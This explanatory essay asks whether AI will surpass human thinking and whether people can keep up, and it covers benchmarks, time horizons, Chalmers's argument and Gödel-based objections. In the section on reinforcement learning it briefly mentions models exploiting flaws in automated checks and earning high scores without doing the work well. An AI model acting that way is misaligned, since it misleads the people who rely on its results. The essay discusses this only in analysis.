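# Will artificial intelligence exceed human thinking, and can people be augmented to keep up?

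## What it would mean for a machine to exceed human thinking

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that takes thought when people do it, such as proving a theorem, translating a letter or writing a program. Most of the present debate concerns large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions, write and reason in words. A developer can also give one of these models tools, such as a web browser or a computer for running code, and let it take many steps towards a goal. People in the field call this an agent.

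Machines overtook people at particular mental tasks long ago. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster and more reliably than any accountant. People disagree about the prospect of superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A calculator meets only part of that definition because it greatly outperforms the best humans only at arithmetic. A chatbot that knew slightly more law, medicine and history than the average person would have the breadth but would not outperform specialists.

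Other people have worked on intelligence augmentation, which means using tools, training or biology to raise what a person can do intellectually, with the person still doing or directing the thinking. Whether augmented people could keep up with machines depends partly on which people we mean.

### Four comparisons

"Better than people" can mean better than an average person, the best expert, a team or institution, or a person using machines. A machine can meet one of these standards years before another.

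Human scores on the same test vary widely with expertise. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects human results on several tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. On GPQA Diamond, people with doctorates (or working towards them) in the relevant field scored 81% in one study and 70% in another. Equally educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. A machine that scored 60% would therefore do far better than educated non-specialists but still worse than specialists. The gap is similar on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, where one doctoral student in computer science scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

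Teams are a higher standard than individuals, or at least a different one. About 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts worked in teams on FrontierMath, a set of research-grade problems, for four and a half hours with internet access. The teams collectively solved 35% of the problems, so the figure does not measure any single member's ability. The Policy Lab found little systematic data even on small groups. Institutions such as hospitals and universities have further advantages that a short test cannot measure: a division of labour, records that outlast any career, laboratories, and the standing to get their decisions carried out.

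When a better AI system comes out, the people it competes with can start using it too, so the standard it has to exceed can rise. A machine could therefore outperform every unaided person and still fail to outperform people who use that same machine. Most published human scores come from people working without AI, so they don't measure how a machine compares with people who use it.

AI does not advance in order from average human ability to expert ability, since some tests that are easy for almost anybody have been hard for it. Researchers call AI's abilities "jagged" because of this unevenness. Three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, a test of visual and physical intuition, and average people scored 77% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. When the Policy Lab kept such tests in its analysis, average people came out as more capable than domain experts, partly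 because researchers had mostly given ordinary people the easy puzzles and experts the hard science.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group or mind across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compared this difference in quality to the difference between people and other animals.

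Thinking faster does not by itself make thinking better. If a chimpanzee's brain ran a thousand times faster, it would get through a lifetime of thoughts in about two weeks, but it still would not work out long division.

Greater numbers don't fully make up for a lack of skill either. A thousand chess beginners who vote on every move may well play better than any one of them, but they are still choosing among moves that occur to beginners.

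Thinking faster also differs from having more thinkers. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses the example of looking up a fact. Someone working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. More thinkers help when they can split the work and do the parts in parallel, but they then have to communicate, which takes effort.

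People disagree about how much it helps to have more people working in a field. In the discussion below that guide, one reader noted that the world may now have a thousand or ten thousand times as many trained composers as eighteenth-century Vienna, but has not produced a thousand Mozarts. The reader thought the limit was organisational, because a field can absorb only so much new work. Others replied that in science the early workers made the easy discoveries, so each later one is harder to make. Both explanations fit the record. In a world with millions of AI researchers, better organisation could lead to a great deal more progress if a field's limited attention is the bottleneck, but much less if the easy discoveries are gone.

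Bostrom adds that although the three forms differ in what they can do directly, each could in time produce the others. A mind that was only faster than ours could put the equivalent of centuries of human work into designing a cleverer one. The chimpanzee example shows that speed differs from quality, but leaves open whether a fast enough mind of human quality could eventually build something better.

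Present systems already have some of the first two advantages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Anyone with enough computing power can also run many copies at once. Most of the argument is about quality.

### Augmentation gain and synergy

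There are two ways to judge how well a person works with a machine, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. Suppose a person alone gets 60% of a set of questions right, a machine alone gets 80%, and the two together get 75%. The augmentation gain is how much better the person does with the machine than alone, here 15 points. Synergy means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. There is no synergy in this example, because the pair scored 5 points below the machine alone.

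| Person alone | Machine alone | Pair | Augmentation gain | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 75% | 15 points | 5 points worse: no synergy |
| 60% | 80% | 85% | 25 points | 5 points better: synergy |
| 60% | 95% | 90% | 30 points | 5 points worse: no synergy |

In the last row of these invented figures, the machine has improved and the augmentation gain has doubled from 15 points to 30, but the person still makes the result worse than the machine's alone. A growing gain is therefore poor evidence that people are keeping up, since a person who copied the machine's answers without reading them would also show a large gain.

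The distinction follows Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), whose *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* reviews experiments that measured how well people and machines performed separately and together. They note that augmentation is still the sensible standard when the job can't be left to the machine for legal, ethical or safety reasons. Neither standard applies to work that a person and a machine can do only together, and the review excluded studies of such work.

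### Benchmarks and two measures built on them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A percentage on a benchmark means little without knowing how hard the questions are. Once the best systems get nearly everything right, the benchmark can no longer separate them, and researchers call it saturated. Showing that a machine has passed people also requires a human baseline, which is the score of some group of people on the same tasks. Human baselines are often weak. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 of them and found shortcomings in how researchers had made them.

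Two measures try to get round the trouble with raw percentages, and both recur in the arguments about how fast AI is improving.

The time horizon expresses ability as a length of human work. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it at METR. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes an average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks several times over. Its success rate usually falls as tasks get longer for humans, and METR fits a curve to the fall. In its simplest form the curve is

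P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success drops off. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Take an agent with a horizon of four hours and, for simplicity, b = 1. It would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and on 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. The same agent can have a horizon of four hours or of one, depending on how much failure the user will put up with.

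The hours in a four-hour horizon measure how difficult the task is for a human, and the agent may finish in a fraction of that time. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The human in the comparison is a professional with about five years' experience who is new to the project, closer to a freelance contractor than to the colleague who built the system. The original tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

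Even within software, time horizons need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined uncertainty in the human times. The time the leading systems take to double their horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Individual horizons were less reliable than this trend, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

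Long tasks are also harder to measure against, because somebody has to time people doing them. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. The human times in the new set are mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

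The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, takes another route and combines many benchmarks (41 in mid-2026) into one scale. It works because models overlap in the tests they have taken. If model A took one benchmark, model C took another and model B took both, B's two scores show which benchmark is harder, and this lets Epoch compare A with C. For each benchmark the expected score follows an S-shaped curve,

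expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

with C for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty and a for the steepness of the curve. A computer fits all these values together from the scores.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. The scale has no maximum. Epoch likens the index to an IQ test. A single score means nothing alone, but comparing scores can show that one model is ahead of another or that progress has sped up. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, and the index shares this fault with the tests it combines.

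Epoch's scale includes no people, so it cannot by itself show that a machine has passed them. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of humans to the closely related scale on which the index rests, treating each group as if it were a model. On technical and scientific tests, skilled generalists scored 1.54, domain experts 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. The gap between domain experts and top performers is thus about twice the gap between skilled generalists and domain experts, so a model that reaches expert level may still be far from exceeding the best people. However, most of these scores rest on two to four data points each, and the tests are closed questions with known answers rather than real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's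 own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the index to estimate whether AI could speed up its own development, and describes both the index and the time horizon as common but flawed measures. Nobody has produced a measure of general ability that avoids these problems.

### Where the positions part

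Three factual questions divide the positions. People who expect machines to go far beyond us and people who expect some barrier to stop them disagree about where machines already outperform the best humans and whether the remaining gaps are closing. The view that people with AI tools will keep up depends on whether a person still adds anything to a machine that is stronger than that person alone. The answer also affects how much biological enhancement, meaning changes to the brain or the genome, could achieve. The third question is how fast AI could improve. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, an acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. Whether Good was right depends on how much AI now speeds up AI research, and on whether that effect could keep growing without more researchers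 or more computing power.

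## The case that machines will far exceed people

The argument starts with the brain as a physical object. A brain consists of living cells, runs on what a body can digest and has to fit inside a skull. Engineers who build computers work under none of these limits. Bostrom compared the two kinds of hardware in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. They differ most in speed, power and size:

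| | Human brain | Computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one element | A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second | A processor runs about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second, using light |
| Power | About 20 watts | Several hundred watts or more for one high-end AI chip |
| Size | Fixed by the skull | A warehouse or larger |

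### What the hardware comparison shows

Neurons are slow, so anything a brain does in under a second can take little more than a hundred steps in sequence. The brain has to do many things in parallel, which restricts the kind of thinking it can do, because many useful algorithms don't split up that way.

Slow signals also limit a brain's size. Suppose every part of a system must be able to send a message to any other part and get an answer within a hundredth of a second. Nerve signals can travel about 60 centimetres each way in that time, so a brain could be no wider than that. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. Human heads are much smaller than 60 centimetres, so the skull and the energy supply are tighter limits on human brains.

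The brain is far more energy-efficient than computers, since it does everything a person can do on less power than an old-fashioned light bulb uses. But a company can add computing power by buying more chips and electricity, whereas an adult's brain can't get any bigger.

A processor runs ten million cycles for every time a neuron fires, but this ratio doesn't show how much faster a machine could think. A brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working at once, and a neuron that combines signals from thousands of others does more in one firing than a processor does in one cycle. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, allows for the extra work in each firing by supposing that it equals a thousand transistor operations. Transistors switch billions of times a second, so the machine would still be at least ten thousand times faster.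 However, the figure of a thousand is only a supposition. The agents that METR has measured are only several times faster than people, so very little of the hardware's speed advantage has led to faster work.

Greater capacity also does not guarantee competence. Sperm whales have brains five times the size of ours. In 2014 Bostrom thought that the best supercomputers already fell within the range of plausible estimates of the brain's processing power, yet no program of the time could do more than a small part of what a person can. The comparison supports only the conclusion that physics allows thinking machines much larger and faster than brains, not that anyone can write the software for them.

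### Advantages of software

The simplest advantage of software, whatever it runs on, is that it can be copied. A human expert takes decades to train, and most of what the expert knows dies with them. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, linked this to the difference in energy use between brains and computers. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but this lets exactly the same model run on physically different machines, so it survives the loss of any one of them.

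Copying AI systems could produce a very large workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power of one leading AI developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI first becomes as good as experts at AI research while costing about as much to run as today's systems. Unlike human workers, identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they may be poor at checking one another's work.

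Developers can also edit software and test the changes far more freely than anyone could with a living person's brain. Bostrom gives the example of a simulated brain, in which a researcher could add neurons to one area, see what happened and undo the change if it made things worse.

Copies of a program can also pool what they learn. A billion copies could synchronise their records every hour, so that each had whatever any of them had learned. People have to teach one another slowly through speech and writing. Pooling requires programs to store knowledge in a common format, which is easier for copies of one program than for programs that different people designed.

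Finally, a developer can record every number inside a model as it runs, and can stop the model and rerun it from the same point. Nobody can do anything close to this with a human brain. The numbers are much harder to understand than to record, so inspecting models has so far been a smaller advantage than copying them.

These advantages only multiply the ability a program already has, so the case needs a separate argument that machines will reach and then exceed human ability.

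### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), set out such an argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence.

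Chalmers counts a machine as superintelligent only if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His time limits are loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon afterwards" means within decades.

The main support for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow physical laws. If engineers could simulate those parts closely enough, the simulation would behave like a brain. Chalmers also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people ought to be able to produce it deliberately. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to critics, gives this second argument a lesser role. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still observe that evolution had produced it there. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence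 that intelligence is easy to produce.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible. Simulating a brain is not either, because a more accurate simulation is only more like the original brain. Machine learning seems extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

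Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the step from human-level AI to something better needs only a small extension, and that more intelligent systems could then find new methods. This answers McDermott, but it depends heavily on the definition of "extendible". Anyone who calls machine learning extendible at the human level is already assuming that it won't stall there.

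The record since 2010 gives the assumption some support. In 2023, according to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems could do only those AI research tasks that take human experts seconds, but they can now do some that take hours to days. Machine learning has come a long way towards expert ability, and whether it goes much further depends partly on what a model can learn from once human examples are no longer good enough.

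The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, the 50th would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But the gains might shrink. If the first step brought 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument. He gives only suggestive evidence against them, such as the large difference between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could.

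Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops people or machines from using the abilities they have. A defeater could be a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. People might also decide not to build such machines, governments might prevent it, or a highly intelligent machine might see no reason to build a successor. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely defeater. When he discussed government prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that their government would not try to stop the work, for fear that another country would build the machines first. A defeater would prevent superintelligence but would not show that it was impossible.

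### Why human intelligence is unlikely to be the ceiling

The second premise would fail if humans were already about as intelligent as anything can be. Advocates argue from evolution that humans are probably near the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation. Bostrom, as quoted on organism.earth, called us "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Our ancestors' intelligence rose over millions of years, and civilisation began only when some species became intelligent enough to start one. That was very recent on the timescale of evolution, so intelligence has had little time to rise much further.

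It would be a strange coincidence if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also close to the maximum that physics allows. McDermott, though sceptical of Chalmers's conclusion, agreed that it would be surprising if the two were the same. The argument removes a reason to expect a ceiling at our level, but it doesn't establish how far intelligence could exceed ours or how hard it would be to get there.

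Chess shows some of the room for machines to exceed people. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player, is far weaker than the best programs, and that writing a program to beat him is no longer particularly difficult. In their view, humans in general are bad at chess, and Carlsen is just much less bad than other people.

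However, chess may overstate how far machines can exceed people, because evolution never selected our ancestors for playing it. Their lives did depend on seeing, moving and judging physical situations. Those tasks have been much harder for computers than chess, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, and humans may be closer to the limit of what is possible in them. Chess is better evidence about recent and abstract skills such as mathematics and programming.

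### If intelligence is not one quantity

One objection is that "more intelligent than any human" assumes a single scale of intelligence. A person can be brilliant at languages and hopeless at geometry, and machines' abilities are even more uneven. IQ doesn't provide such a scale, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people. A programmer could also write special routines for IQ questions that would be useless for anything else.

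Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a scale for any agent, human or machine. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed it mathematically as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

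The formula gives a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it got a lot of reward at chess and almost none anywhere else. A crude program that only tallied which actions had led to reward would score higher, since it would do a little better than chance in a vast number of environments.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of language can put any agent a computer could run arbitrarily close to the top of the scale. It can also put AIXI, the theoretical agent that the original scale ranks highest, arbitrarily close to the bottom. Agents can therefore be ranked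 on a single scale, but the ranking depends on which language is chosen.

Chalmers offers a version of the argument that does not require a single measure of intelligence. It depends on some ability that helps to produce more of itself. Programming is a plausible candidate, since a better programmer may be able to write a still better programming system. The argument also depends on the abilities we care about improving along with programming. Scientific reasoning might well do so, but it is much less clear that wisdom would.

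If superintelligence means greatly outperforming the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, it doesn't need a single scale of intelligence either, because one can compare people and machines task by task. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that even human intelligence isn't general, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disputes. Goldfeder's group still thinks AI should aim to exceed people at every important task, and expects a specialised system to usually beat a general one with the same resources. If they are right, many different machines might overtake people in different fields, with no single machine ahead in all of them.

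### Learning past human examples

A more practical objection is that a language model seems unable to surpass the people it imitates, because it starts by learning to predict the next word in text that they wrote.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They trained models to predict the next move in games between human players rated no higher than a set limit. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move nearly every time. The model then in effect takes a majority vote among the players it learned from, which cancels many of their mistakes because different players blunder in different ways.

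But the model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of variety in its training games. A model can therefore surpass the people it imitates by removing their errors, but this improvement seems to reach a limit fairly soon.

Machines have gone much further without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and beat leading programs at all three. It didn't need a human teacher because the rules determine who has won, so it could learn something from every game about which moves worked.

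Developers now do something similar with language models. *Reinforcement learning* means letting a program try things and adjusting it to do more of what earns a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a computer can check the result automatically. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe how this works in mathematics and programming. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each answer with the known solution or runs the code to see whether it passes its tests. In a common version from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each attempt then gets a score:

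score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that useful reasoning habits can emerge this way without anyone programming them in.

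If all eight attempts fail, however, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs new ways of reasoning on these problems. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the method gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says a model has gained a new ability if it can now solve a problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. If the original could solve the problem occasionally, the model has only become more reliable.

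Experiments suggest that reinforcement learning both makes models more reliable at what they can already do and adds some new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each. Short training had mainly made the model more reliable, although much longer training seemed to improve its reasoning modestly. *KARL* (2026), which trained agents to work with knowledge, reports a larger effect, with the trained model doing better in two attempts than the original did in sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original could never have succeeded. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mostly improves reliability where a model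 already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

Greater reliability could still help a model surpass the people it learned from. If a model finds a correct solution once in a thousand attempts, and a program can recognise it, training can make such solutions common. The improved model may then occasionally solve problems that were out of reach before, and the process can repeat. No person needs to have solved the problems first. The school mathematics experiment doesn't test this, because people already knew the answers. But Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research.

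The process also needs a supply of problems of the right difficulty. Yang and colleagues describe systems in which one part sets problems for another, the solver, and makes them harder or easier as the solver improves, much as AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength. These systems can go wrong if the problems become repetitive or impossible, or if the solver learns to exploit flaws in the checking.

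Many kinds of work have no reliable automatic check. No program can reliably judge whether a novel is good, and a business strategy may take years to prove wise or unwise. Developers can train another model to act as judge, but its scores only approximate what people want, and a model under training may learn to get high scores without doing the work well. In biology the check may be a slow and expensive experiment. Chan and colleagues regard AI research itself as a favourable case, because agents can quickly test whether a change helped. They see how widely the method will work elsewhere as the key question in whether a shortage of data will hold AI back.

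## Arguments that machines cannot exceed people, or only in speed

A shortage of problems whose answers a computer can check might slow machines down or confine them to certain kinds of work. Some philosophers and scientists have made the much stronger claim that no machine could match human thinking, or that a machine could exceed it only in speed and memory. To support this, they need a limit that applies to machines but not to people, because a problem that neither can solve doesn't put people ahead.

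### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, exact enough for a computer to apply. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some truths of arithmetic.

Gödel found a way to encode facts about proofs as facts about numbers. For any such system, he could then build a formula G that amounts to "this formula cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical task it can carry out. That would contradict G, making the system inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

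The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem proves that minds are not machines. A machine, he said, is a concrete version of a formal system, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that it can't produce as true but that we can see to be true. He concluded that however good the machine is, a person can do at least one thing that it can't.

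The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a variant, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the assumption that F captures that reasoning. The mathematician can then conclude that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel formula, so the mathematician has gone beyond the system that was supposed to capture all their reasoning.

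The argument's weak point is its claim that people can know their own reasoning is sound. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Even experts can get this wrong for a few simple axioms whose consistency may seem obvious. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that looked self-evident, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Nobody could vouch for the consistency of a program as large as a modern AI system, or of a human brain. Krajewski (2020) goes further and concludes from Gödel's theorems that we can't prove our own consistency.

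The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is a version of G for people. If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. This is hardly evidence that other people think in a way that Lucas couldn't.

Raatikainen, a philosopher who is also a critic of the argument, says logicians have rejected it as far back as Gödel and Alan Turing. Lucas did not give it up, but in *Satan stultified* (2003) he accepted that it needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones.

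Even if the Gödel argument were sound, it would do little to rule out superintelligence. It applies only to consistent machines, and language models contradict themselves fairly often, as people do. A machine that could never prove its own Gödel formula might also still be far better than people at medicine, engineering and nearly all of mathematics.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, have proved a narrower result with the same tools. They consider an AI system that judges whether computer programs always stop, and that may answer "don't know". The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and people trust it if they assume that it is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan then construct a program that takes two inputs, another program P and a record of the AI judging P:

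1. If the record is genuine and the AI concluded that P always stops, the program runs P on those same two inputs and returns a different answer from P's.
2. Otherwise it stops at once.

If the AI is accurate, this program always stops, because it runs only programs that the AI has correctly judged to stop. But the AI can never judge that this program always stops. If it did, someone could give the program itself as P, together with the record of that judgment, and the program would have to return an answer different from its own. Anyone who trusts the AI can therefore prove something that the AI can't. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted and at human level at once.

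A system counts as below human level in this argument if there is even one problem that a person can provably solve and the system can't. That is a far stricter test than outperforming people at nearly everything. The person's advantage also comes from being outside the system and assuming it can be trusted. A second AI given the same assumption could write the same proof.

### Systems that nobody can model

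Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that the nature of the brain makes artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the case and answer their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They are materialists, who hold that the mind is entirely physical. Their reasoning is that a computer runs algorithms and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what that system does.

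Landgrebe and Smith distinguish what they call logic systems, whose behaviour equations can capture, from complex systems such as the brain, the body and human society. Complex systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and respond differently in different contexts, so they never settle into a fixed range of possible states. The formal core of the argument is that such systems are non-ergodic, which means that the average over one long history can differ from the average over many separate histories.

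They illustrate this with a gamble. In each round a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90. Over a long game almost every player loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Someone who knew only the average across players would wrongly advise each of them to keep playing.

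Machine learning assumes that the cases a system will meet come from the same distribution as the cases it learned from. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails in human life. Each conversation creates a context that has never existed before, so a system that did well on past data may still fail on new cases. People can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as this ability.

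In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to the book, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) points out that most AI researchers want a machine that does what the brain does, by whatever method works, rather than a copy of the brain. A machine could match human performance without containing a model of a human being, just as two programs can sort the same list in completely different ways.

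Rapaport also objects to Landgrebe and Smith's demand for perfection. They want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it either. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement even without such a proof.

The claim of impossibility also depends on whether future mathematics could model complex systems. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", and Rapaport notes that this doesn't rule out unknown types. Landgrebe and Smith answered in 2026 that they don't think the human mind can create the mathematics required. They may be right, but they offer no proof.

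Another difficulty is that a machine may succeed even if nothing guarantees that it will. A human brain has also learned from a limited past, and no theorem guarantees that it will respond well tomorrow. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is a physical object and that it usually does respond well. Evolution produced it without equations. They would need to explain why trial and error can produce this ability in living tissue but not in a computer.

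Landgrebe and Smith have a good answer to the common objection that a computer could simulate a brain. The objection rests on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. Copying a brain exactly is therefore a poor plan for building AI, but Rapaport's point is that AI doesn't require an exact copy.

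Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model did not reliably solve. About 59% of the problems had serious flaws, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith grant that flawed tests don't show that machines lack the ability. But they predict that truly new tests will reveal that machines can't handle sequences of words or symbols that were absent from their training.

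Mathematics already provides tests of this kind. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled a question about multiplying matrices, and the proof can't have been in the training material because nobody had found it. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and so counts as a logic system. But then the limit they claim would apply only to open-ended practical and social life, and machines could go far beyond people in mathematics and perhaps in much of science and programming.

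### Whether learning to be human is intractable

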